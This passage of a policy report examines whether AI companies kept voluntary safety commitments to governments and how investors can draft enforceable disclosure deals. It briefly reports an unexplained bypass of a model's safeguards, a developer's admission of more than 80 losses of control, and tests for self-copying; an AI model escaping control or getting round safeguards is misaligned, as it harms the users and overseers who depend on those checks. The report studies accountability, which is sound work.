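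Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly".

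On 30 October the government refused to release any part of another 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

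The public therefore knows the framework's title, date and length, but not which models it covers or whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises both questions, among others. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are one person's argument.

### Is it enough to tell officials?

The best argument for private disclosure is that some information is dangerous to publish. For example, if Amazon had published a working way around Fable 5's safeguards, attackers could have used it before Anthropic had a fix. Instead, Amazon took its report to officials within days of the release. But it did so without any deal, so the episode supports having a private channel more than it supports the promises Anthropic made afterwards.

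It also shows how little had to stay secret. By 30 June Anthropic had published what the technique achieved, how the company responded and how well the fix worked, without explaining how to repeat the attack.

Officials can also act on what they learn, while an investor with the same information could at most file a shareholder proposal. The Commerce Department's order, which removed two models from the market three days after their release, supports this argument. California's lawsuit is weaker support, because Bonta announced his investigation after Hugging Face and OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack, and nothing suggests that a private meeting prompted it.

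A company may also be more candid with officials than with the public. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control supports this, although the company was under investigation at the time, and its alleged refusal to supply the details suggests otherwise. The businesses whose computers might be at risk learned the number only when the state included it in a lawsuit.

The argument against disclosing information only to officials is that nobody else can apply the four checks. Lutnick negotiated with Anthropic and then vouched for it. An official in that position has the same temptation to call the result a success as a campaigner who has just announced a victory. Officials don't always give in to it, however. Both attorneys general pursued OpenAI within about a year of approving its plans.

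Private terms can also change without notice. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 until the government asked for a limited one. Within days of the executive order, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Center for American Progress notes that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other. There is no evidence that they have, but under the present rules there probably wouldn't be any even if they had. The think tank still accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, as long as it must disclose the restriction and a court can review it.

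When the information goes only to officials, other developers can't learn from it either. AGCM publishes its decisions, but a smaller American developer can't look up what its government expects before a release.

Most of these objections are to secret terms, and officials can publish the terms of a deal while keeping the information private. California did this with OpenAI. Its meetings with the company are closed, but because the memorandum is public, critics could point out in September 2026 that OpenAI still owed the nonprofit a second independent director, and could later confirm that it had appointed one. Outsiders can't do the same for the federal framework. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold test methods and unfixed vulnerabilities, but a much weaker reason to withhold a list of what companies must hand over and when.

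## The comparison: how far AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Most of the 16 develop their own AI models. Their commitments included testing new models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The White House published the commitments in 2023 but set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

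Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

### How published evidence becomes a score

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a criterion for each. They looked at what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each criterion these documents showed it met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

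One indicator comes from the commitment on model weights, which included "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal them. To get the point, a company needed a programme that covered its own models or AI services. Four of the 16 results show how the scoring worked:

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme | 1 |
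| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Salesforce | It sells insider threat detection, but with no clear sign that it protects its own AI this way | 0 |
| Palantir | It develops no frontier model, as far as they knew, so it got the point by default | 1 |

Anthropic earned its point for a passage in a policy, which doesn't show whether the programme would catch anyone. OpenAI scored zero, but it may have had a good programme and kept quiet about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish evidence. On the other seven, a company may have scored low despite good conduct, or high because it reported well.

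Palantir's default points also explain a discrepancy between two reported averages. In the published summary, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but a table in the full paper gives 23%. Palantir has a score of zero in the lower average and full marks in the higher one.

### Many product descriptions, few safety results

OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83%, and the average was 52%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

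The companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on watermarking and other ways to label AI-generated images and sound. This figure is inflated too, because companies whose models make neither images nor sound got full marks by default. The eight companies whose models make images or sound averaged 84%. Anthropic got four of its 24 points by default, and without those four indicators it would have scored 77% instead of 80%.

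The scores are most informative about public reporting, because a company that publishes nothing has come close to breaking that commitment. All 16 companies described what their main models or systems could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety tests for severe risks. A company has a commercial reason to advertise its model's abilities and much less reason to publish worrying test results. Some of the other 11 could argue that the commitment didn't apply to them, because it covered only models more powerful than those already available.

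A company can also earn a point despite weak practice. The companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first commitments, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog AI Lab Watch as saying that a reward programme could exclude many problems with models and still comply. For example, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme left out problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them. Their disagreement about a public programme suggests that the promise needed a clearer definition.

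Neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test whether a model could copy itself, although the commitments mention that risk. Meta told Transformer that it instead tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks without human help, which could be an early sign of the same danger.

These scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

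### The frameworks promised in Seoul

AI companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total had reached 20 by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds.

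Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. The eight signatories without one include IBM, Samsung, the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. Judged only by whether they published a framework, 60% of the companies kept their promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, assesses how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

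Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Canadian developer Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer standard may be what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best existing version of every item would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI may have a conflict of interest over G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which came third, because it helped write G42's framework.

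Vague wording is a bigger problem for outsiders than the low scores suggest. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept in terms outsiders could verify. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Most also describe a pause in development as something the company may consider, and leave the final decision to its leaders. If a company with such a framework released a dangerous model, an outsider who had seen every test result still couldn't tell whether the company had broken its promise.

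Stelling and colleagues see a reason for some of this flexibility, because nobody yet knows which protections will work against risks that have not appeared. That is a good reason to leave methods open, but a less convincing one for omitting who decides or what result would trigger the decision.

The scores cover only what the frameworks promise. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 75% for its promise to disclose information about risks, although it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model report.

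### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

The best-documented dispute over a Seoul promise concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had agreed to publicly disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline of what happened next, and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) extends it to August.

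| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released an "experimental" version to everyone, without safety information |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Published a six-page model report that didn't mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Added that outsiders had tested the model, without naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer report |
| 29 August | Told Fortune that the UK's AI Security Institute was among the testers |

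Google made the last statement after 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its word. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments. In April it had defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental. That defence is weak, because anyone could use the model for free.

But the Seoul promise set no deadline for a model report, so a late one doesn't clearly break it. PauseAI itself says the delay broke only the spirit of the commitments. PauseAI has a stronger case on another promise, to explain whether governments take part in assessing a model's risks. Google didn't answer that question when Fortune asked in April, or in the reports it published over the next two months.

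Google told TIME magazine that it had given the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release it. Four developers had made a similar promise at the UK's 2023 summit, where they agreed to let the government test models before release. Three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

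Outside pressure probably influenced what Google disclosed about its testers, since each addition followed public questions or criticism. It probably had less effect on the report itself, which Google had already said it would publish. The lawmakers also asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. Either change would have made it much easier to judge the next delay.

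OpenAI decided that its promises did not cover GPT-4.1 and published no safety report for it, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company had more capable ones. Meta published a report for Llama 4, but Nolan describes it as about as short and limited as Google's first one.

### xAI's draft limits

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. It missed that date, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, whose finding Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version appeared in August.

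xAI released Grok 4 between the February draft and the August version. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) covered the missing documentation at the time. The February draft had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The August version no longer contained those thresholds.

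xAI may have had a good technical reason to drop the thresholds, and a draft is not a final promise. But the company published no explanation. Anyone who read only the August framework would not know that Grok 4 had gone past an earlier limit.

Soon afterwards, The Information reported that xAI had broken the new framework too, when it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch had spotted the breach by comparing company documents, which it could do only because xAI had published a framework. This gives some support to the hope that published rules help outsiders hold a company to account. The Midas Project's criticism in May may also have led xAI to publish the final version sooner, though it was still three months late.

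### Did a framework ever hold back a release?

Some frameworks do seem to have affected how companies released their models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A framework is supposed to work this way, requiring the company to add protection before release when a test result reaches a threshold.

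It is better evidence of changed conduct than anything the investors' deals have produced so far, because extra safeguards can slow a company down and make its product refuse some harmless requests. But the companies ran the tests and chose the safeguards themselves, and even without a framework they might have taken the same precautions to avoid lawsuits or a scandal.

It is harder to tell whether a framework delayed or restricted a release. OpenAI's safety committee asked for two delays, but it can do so even when a model is within the framework's thresholds, so the requests may have had nothing to do with the framework. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a few partners in June 2026, but the risk of misuse would be an obvious reason to do so even without a written policy.

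Even where a framework did matter, the Seoul summit was only partly responsible. METR dates the first of these policies to September 2023, eight months before the summit, so some companies had promised the same thing without a government asking. The summit more likely prompted companies such as xAI, which published its first draft nine months afterward.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its framework that removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind, because Anthropic published a long explanation of why it thought the change was right.

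A serious argument for such a change is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company in this way. The opposing worry is that companies will lower their standards together. Google DeepMind's framework now lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released, so a careless release by one company can make the next one easier to justify.

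Anthropic's explanation also gave no indication of 27 of the 86 material changes Zhu found in the new version. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

Zhu examined twelve revisions by seven developers and found that about 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes the 173 new commitments he counted. If each of those is a gain, the totals are close, with 230 losses and about 250 gains. But these totals give every change equal weight, and losing a promise to pause is more serious than gaining a promise to hold a workshop.

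Some of the weakened commitments directly affect outsiders. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. OpenAI's list of twelve changes omitted this one. In its draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so.

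### When the promises became duties

California has made some of these promises enforceable. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

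Late in the bill's passage, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally. Developers now send the state confidential summaries of those assessments instead. The new maximum is far below the penalty DeepSeek risks in Italy for breaking its promises about warnings in a chat window.

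Much of the information SB 53 requires goes only to officials. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. The public will get combined, anonymised information about incidents in annual reports, which the law firm ZwillGen says are required only from January 2027.

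SB 53 requires developers to follow whatever framework they write, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. A prosecutor could prove that a company failed to notify the police "immediately", but would struggle to prove a violation if the framework said only that the company "may" notify them. A developer can also weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to list what it changed.

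The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a bargain. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's mandatory duties. In return, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and reassess it at least once a year. It must also send the office every update within five business days, with an account of how and why the framework changed.

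The AI Office can therefore compare versions even if a company removes the old ones from its website. Anthropic now has a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts the framework. The public can read Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the earlier texts.

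Moving a promise into a compliance document doesn't necessarily weaken it, though. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its main framework to its compliance document. If SB 53 applies to the compliance document rather than the main framework, those commitments may now be easier to enforce.

So far there is little sign that the new duties have made revisions clearer. In the three revisions before 2026 that came with an account from the developer, the accounts did not clearly identify 60% of the material changes. In the five since SB 53 took effect, the share was 67%. These are too few revisions to show that the accounts got worse.

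xAI may be an early test of the law. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with SB 53. xAI (2026) replaced that framework on 30 June. Zhu counted 44 material changes between the two versions, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published account of the revision. He doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, and xAI may have published a justification that he didn't find. But anyone at the attorney general's office could ask the company for it.

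It is unconfirmed whether California has penalised any developer under SB 53, or whether the AI Office has acted against anyone who signed the code. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other state laws, so it doesn't yet show whether a court would enforce a framework.

### How the commitments compare with the deals

*Delivery* by the AI companies was worse than in the regulators' deals and no better than in the investors' deals with clear terms. Eight Seoul signatories had not published a framework more than two years after the summit, while the deals with UnitedHealth and Microsoft at least produced a document. Disney and Comcast may have done no better than the eight, but their promises were too vague to check.

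Mistral made both kinds of promise. It still has no safety framework, but it quickly did most of what it had offered AGCM. The threat of a fine probably explains some of the difference, but it doesn't explain all of it, because a framework takes far more work than a warning and some translation.

The voluntary commitments did better than the investors' deals on *novelty*. Outsiders can learn from a good framework which abilities a developer considers dangerous, and they can find the developer's test results in a good model report. Foley Hoag's assessment of Microsoft was the only comparably revealing document to come out of the investors' deals.

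The safeguards that developers added in 2025 are a more substantial change in conduct than any that followed the investors' deals. The evidence of changed conduct is still clearer for the regulators' deals, because anyone in Italy could see OpenAI's age checks. For most of the White House commitments, the only public evidence is what companies wrote about their own conduct.

The voluntary commitments did worst on *cause*, meaning whether they changed what companies did. The companies that scored highest were often already doing much of what they promised, and several had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The leading developers also made their promises at about the same time, which left no comparable group without commitments, whereas ChatGPT in Italy could be compared with ChatGPT elsewhere.

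Several differences make this comparison rough. Wang and colleagues scored every company that signed, including those that did almost nothing, whereas private deals that failed may never have become public. Investors mostly settled with companies that use AI, while governments mostly dealt with developers. The promises also differed greatly in how much they required. A company can write a section of an annual report in a few weeks, but keeping a promise to withhold a dangerous model could cost it billions.

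Unlike SHARE, governments also kept all their means of pressure. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues. California was still free to legislate and passed SB 53, so a large developer there can now be penalized for ignoring the kind of document that Anthropic and others first published voluntarily.

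## Writing a deal that can be checked, and acting when it fails

Unlike a government, an investor who withdraws a shareholder proposal has only what the company agreed to in writing.

Haan's *Shareholder Proposal Settlements and the Private Ordering of Public Elections* examines 42 agreements from 2009 to 2015 in which companies promised to disclose their political spending. Some were contracts of several pages signed by both sides, and others were a few emails followed by a withdrawal letter. Ten of the companies, or 24%, never kept their agreement or had stopped keeping it by January 2016. Four had stopped reporting, three reported less than they had promised, and three had removed their reports from the web after a merger or takeover. A clause that binds any future owner takes little effort to write and might have prevented those last three failures.

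### What to ask for, and who writes it

| Request | In its favour | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Cheap to produce, and critics can later quote it against the company | The wording rules nothing out, or the company quietly rewrites it |
| A process, such as human review of refusals | Closer to what staff do each day | The process exists but hardly ever changes a decision |
| Figures | Comparable from year to year | The company changes a definition, or the number moves for some other reason |
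| An outside assessment | Can find problems that the company missed or would not report | The scope shrinks after the deal, or the company ignores the advice |

Figures suit most companies that use AI, because an insurer's refusals or a recruiter's rejections are easy to count. They suit developers less well, because whether a developer skipped a safety test before a release is a yes-or-no question. A better promise from a developer is a dated record of each test and of who approved the release. An investor who doesn't yet know which figure matters could ask for an outside assessment first and use it to choose the figures for the next deal.

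Having the company write the report costs least because it already has the data, but it will tend to choose the flattering parts. An outside author can be blunter, as Foley Hoag was when it had editorial control at Microsoft, but only about what falls within its terms of reference. The agreement should therefore list the products, customers and countries that the report will cover.

Investors can also share a template. By Haan's account, 49 of the 52 proposals on election spending in 2014 followed one written by the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit. This saved each investor the work of drafting and made the resulting policies easier to compare. The AI proposals of 2024 also shared most of their wording, but nobody appears to have published a standard text for the settlements.

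### A deadline that falls before the next filing season

US companies accept shareholder proposals once a year, several months before the annual meeting. If an investor withdraws a proposal, the company usually faces no vote on the subject until the following year's meeting, even if it behaves badly. Missing an agreed deadline therefore has few consequences for the company unless the investor still has time to file again.

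The deadline for Microsoft's human rights assessment was badly timed. In October 2021, investors withdrew their proposal in return for a report due in late 2022, but proposals for Microsoft's December meetings are filed in the summer. By the time the report was late, the 2022 filing season had closed, and the investors could not have forced a vote before December 2023. UnitedHealth's promise of a report within the next quarter was better timed, because it left SHARE months to read the report before the next filing season.

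A staged withdrawal reduces the problem further. The investor withdraws the proposal only after the company has delivered something, such as last year's figures or a signed contract with an outside assessor. Companies prefer to settle before they send out the voting papers, but PRI's *A Guide to Filing Impactful Shareholder Proposals* (2023) notes that some markets accept a later withdrawal, which the company then has to announce.

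The company also takes a risk, since the investor could accept the figures and then refuse to withdraw. The agreement can deal with this by requiring the investor to withdraw within a few days of publication. Timing is a harder problem, because talks may end only weeks before the papers go to print, which is enough time to publish existing figures but not to commission a study.

### What "proprietary" lets a company leave out

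In their AI proposals at Apple and UnitedHealth, investors themselves allowed the company to "omit information that is proprietary, privileged, or violative of contractual obligations". Rinkerman, a lawyer sceptical of such proposals, thinks this exemption very substantially limits what investors could obtain. Trade secrecy or confidentiality probably covers many details of how a company adopts and uses AI.

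Companies do need some exemption. A competitor could use a detailed description of a model to copy it. A company that publishes legal advice can lose the right to keep that advice from its opponents in court, which would have mattered to UnitedHealth when patients were suing it. A company that buys its AI may have promised the supplier to keep test results secret. Without an exemption, the board could object that the request would force the company to break a contract.

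"Proprietary" has no obvious limit. In everyday use it covers anything a company owns, including its own record of how often its software is wrong. The company also decides when to apply the exemption and doesn't have to disclose that it has. A reader who finds nothing about complaints in a report can't tell whether the company withheld its complaints procedure or never had one. An AI user could also sign a new confidentiality agreement with its supplier after the deal, then cite that agreement as the reason for an omission.

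The second limit in the UnitedHealth request, as reproduced by PRI, is that the report should be prepared "at a reasonable cost". A company that doesn't want to calculate an error rate can say the calculation is too expensive.

An investor doesn't have to copy any of this from the proposal into the agreement. Narrower wordings are available:

| Wording | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
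|---|---|---|
| "Trade secrets" in place of "proprietary information" | Covers only information that is valuable because competitors don't have it | The company still decides alone |
| A closed list, such as source code, model weights, patient records and legal advice | Everything else has to appear | The company will ask for a longer list |
| Named items that the company may never omit | Protects the facts that the deal was about | The rest of the report may be thin |
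| A note on each omission, with its subject and the reason | Readers can see the gap and ask about it | The note may be vague |
| Only contracts older than the deal count | Prevents new secrecy clauses | Old contracts may already cover too much |
| An outside reviewer reads what the company withheld | Someone independent tests the reasons | It costs money, and the company may refuse access |

A deal is probably most useful when it combines the named items with the notes on omissions. Neither forces a company to reveal a real secret. If a supplier's contract forbids an insurer to publish the software's error rate, the insurer could say so in a note, which would itself give patients and regulators new information.

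Companies can also leave things out by setting a minimum size. Dow Chemical agreed in 2009 to disclose its contributions to trade associations, and the letter recording the deal set no minimum. But its 2013 disclosure listed only associations that had received at least $50,000. A year later Dow lowered the minimum to $25,000, and the list grew from 25 organisations to 35. An AI company could similarly limit its report by promising to cover only "material" or "high-risk" systems. The agreement should define any such term and require the company to say how many systems fall outside it.

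### Who checks, and against what

Some of the investors Haan interviewed did not monitor the companies they had settled with, relying instead on the press or the Center for Political Accountability to notice problems. She suggests this is because investors get their publicity when they announce a deal, while checking compliance costs money and can only detract from the success.

Very little checking can be enough to get a company to keep an agreement. The coal company Peabody Energy had agreed to report its political spending every year, but in October 2015 its website still had no report for 2014. Peabody posted the report after Haan asked the company and the investor about it. An agreement could name the person who will read each report and the date by which they will publish their verdict.

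A company's figures are more reliable when they can be checked against a second record. In 2012 the insurer Aetna accidentally revealed, in a filing to insurance regulators, $3.3 million in payments to a politically active non-profit that its voluntary report had left out. Its chief executive said the money was for "educational activities" and that the company didn't have to disclose it. Without the filing, outsiders would not have known there was an omission to challenge. An investor choosing between two measures should therefore prefer the one that the company also reports to a regulator. If there is no such record, an auditor can recalculate the figures from the raw data, and the agreement should require the auditor to confirm the numbers, not just the "process" behind them.

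PRI advises investors to ask companies to make their commitments public, to track progress and to be ready to escalate. A manager at the Church of England Pensions Board says in the guide that the fund has dropped planned proposals on the condition that the company publish its promise. This advice is sound, but PRI's guidance on withdrawals doesn't cover the legal form of the agreement, which determines what an investor can do after a breach.

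### If the company breaks its word

The usual remedy is to file the proposal again, and this can work. Cebula and Jun found that unions tend to resubmit proposals that won high support the year before, and that they withdraw about half of these before the meeting, which suggests that many companies settle the second time. But refiling takes a year, and a fund that sells its shares after the deal loses its right to file. Other shareholders may not know there was an agreement to enforce.

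The company may also argue that its thin report has already "substantially implemented" the request. According to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*, this argument accounted for 23% of excluded proposals in the 2026 season, compared with 7.8% and 11.6% in the two seasons before. An investor can block this argument in advance by having the company agree that the promised report will not count as implementation if it omits any listed item.

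Shareholders may lose the right to file proposals. SEC staff announced in August 2026 that they would withdraw from their traditional role in disputes over proposals, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). McRitchie warns that the SEC could vote to abolish the shareholder proposal rule, Rule 14a-8, before the 2027 season, and that proposals would then depend partly on bylaws that boards can often change without asking shareholders. Any deal signed now should have a remedy that doesn't rely on the rule.

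*Voting against directors* would still be possible if the rule were abolished, because directors must still stand for election. But it is a blunt response to a late report, and the proxy advisers' policies give little help. Gibson Dunn (2013) describes an ISS policy, starting in 2014, of recommending votes against directors who ignored a proposal with majority support. A withdrawn proposal never gets a vote, so the policy would not apply if a company broke the promise that led to the withdrawal.

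The investor would have to persuade other shareholders directly, which has become harder. Altiorem reports that since January 2026 SEC staff have restricted the use of the agency's public filing system by shareholders who own less than $5 million of a company's stock. A larger investor can threaten to send out its own voting papers. The asset manager Trillium made that threat at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, which then agreed to put a proposal on greenhouse gases on the ballot.

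*Going to court* over a broken withdrawal agreement seems legally sound in principle but is largely untested. Haan argues that the agreement is a contract, since each side gives up something of value, and that courts should enforce it. When she wrote, in 2016, no institutional investor had tried. Investors did sue six companies in the 2026 season, but over proposals that the companies had kept off the ballot, according to Mondaq's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform*.

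Most of the agreements in Haan's study had no end date, which could make them harder to enforce. A judge might decide that the company owed only one year of reports, because the investor had given up only one year's vote. Stating how long the company must report solves this. Damages are a less obvious problem, because nobody could calculate how much a missing AI report costs a pension fund. The fund might win its case and receive almost nothing, so the agreement should say that it may ask the court to order publication.

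Shareholders can also sue for information without having an agreement to enforce. In 2013 New York State's pension fund sued the chip company Qualcomm in Delaware for access to its internal records on political spending, and Qualcomm quickly settled by agreeing to new disclosures. Delaware has since narrowed shareholders' access to such records, so the threat of a lawsuit is probably weaker today.

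*A notice in the proxy statement* is the easiest way to strengthen a promise. After settling with an investor, Boeing named the investor in its 2013 proxy statement and linked to the new disclosure. Federal law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in proxy statements, so a company has more reason to honour a promise it has repeated there. Haan cautions that nobody has established whether such a general sentence would count as material.

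Italy backs its binding commitments with fines, which investors cannot impose. An investor can instead write a consequence into the deal by having the company agree in advance to put the original proposal on the next ballot if it misses the deadline. Microsoft's reported promise to keep accepting proposals through 2027 suggests that companies will sometimes bargain over access to the ballot.

### One promise, written twice

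Suppose the pension fund at Merrow Health, the invented insurer, has filed a second proposal after learning how little time nurses spend on reviews. Merrow offers to "report on our use of AI" if the fund withdraws it. The fund replies with the following terms, in which all dates and figures are invented.

1. By 1 March 2027, Merrow will publish three figures for home-nursing claims that its software recommended refusing: the median time a nurse spent on each review, the share of recommendations that nurses overturned, and the share of decided appeals that patients won. It will give them for March to August of 2024, 2025 and 2026, with the number of cases behind each.
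2. The fund will withdraw its proposal within five days of publication.
3. By 15 October 2027 and 15 October 2028, Merrow will publish the same figures for March to August of that year, using the same definitions.
4. Merrow may not omit any of these figures. It may omit source code, patient records and legal advice, and it will state the subject of any other omission and the reason for it.
5. A named auditor will recalculate the figures from the claims records.
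6. If Merrow is more than 30 days late, or the auditor can't confirm a figure, Merrow will put the fund's proposal on the ballot at its next annual meeting, whether or not federal rules require it. These terms bind any new owner and last until the 2029 meeting.

In the baseline, the median review took one minute in all three years, nurses overturned 2% of recommendations, and patients won about 70% of appeals. For 2027, Merrow reports a median review of six minutes, with 9% of recommendations overturned and 58% of appeals won. Under the vague promise, it would have published two pages on its "responsible AI principles" whenever it chose.

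| Check | "Report on our use of AI" | The rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Passes, since almost any text would | Passes if all three figures appear by 15 October and the auditor confirms them |
| New | Fails, because the pages repeat Merrow's earlier report | Passes: a state audit had already revealed the review time and the overturn rate, but the appeal results and the yearly figures are new |
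| Conduct | Can't be judged, because nothing was measured | Passes on review time, with the other two figures pointing the same way |
| Cause | No measured change to explain | Three flat years followed by a jump suggest that the deal mattered, unless a new state rule or a lawsuit arrived in the same year |

The terms include the number of cases because percentages alone can mislead. If the software recommended 10,000 refusals in 2026 and nurses overturned 2% of them, Merrow would have refused 9,800 claims. If it recommended 12,000 in 2027 and nurses overturned 9%, Merrow would have refused 10,920. Nurses would be taking their reviews more seriously, but more patients would have gone without care.

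### When firm terms end the talks

Merrow might reject all six terms. Support for AI proposals is now so low that Merrow may prefer a vote to publishing its one-minute reviews. If the fund then refuses a vague report, it could end up with a poor vote result that the board can quote for years.

Wording that is too demanding can also hurt the proposal itself. PRI lists "too demanding or prescriptive" resolutions among the possible reasons for falling support. Prescriptive proposals are easier for companies to exclude, too. White & Case's *Corp Fin Issues Staff Legal Bulletin 14M* (2025) explains that, under the SEC staff's guidance, a company could be allowed to exclude one proposal but not another on the same subject solely because the first was more prescriptive. An investor can avoid much of this risk by keeping the proposal broad and putting the detail in the agreement, which shareholders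 don't vote on.

Chioffi (2026), in *Privately Negotiated Withdrawals*, argues that climate investors should rely more on negotiated deals now that votes have become less successful. But weak votes also reduce what a company will offer.

Asking for firm terms doesn't always end the talks, however. Most of the companies in Haan's study accepted specific rules on what to report and how often, and Altiorem counts at least seven settlements on political contributions in the 2026 season. Those investors were asking for something that many large companies already published. A fund that asked an insurer for its review times would be among the first to do so, and would probably meet more resistance.

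If the fund has to make concessions, it should start with the terms that are most burdensome for Merrow. It could settle for one figure instead of three, accept a single follow-up report, or begin with claims in one state. It should keep the date, the fixed definitions and the notes on omissions, because they add very little burden for a company that intends to honor the deal. If Merrow refuses even those, the fund will have learned what the promised report would probably look like, and it can still insist on a vote.
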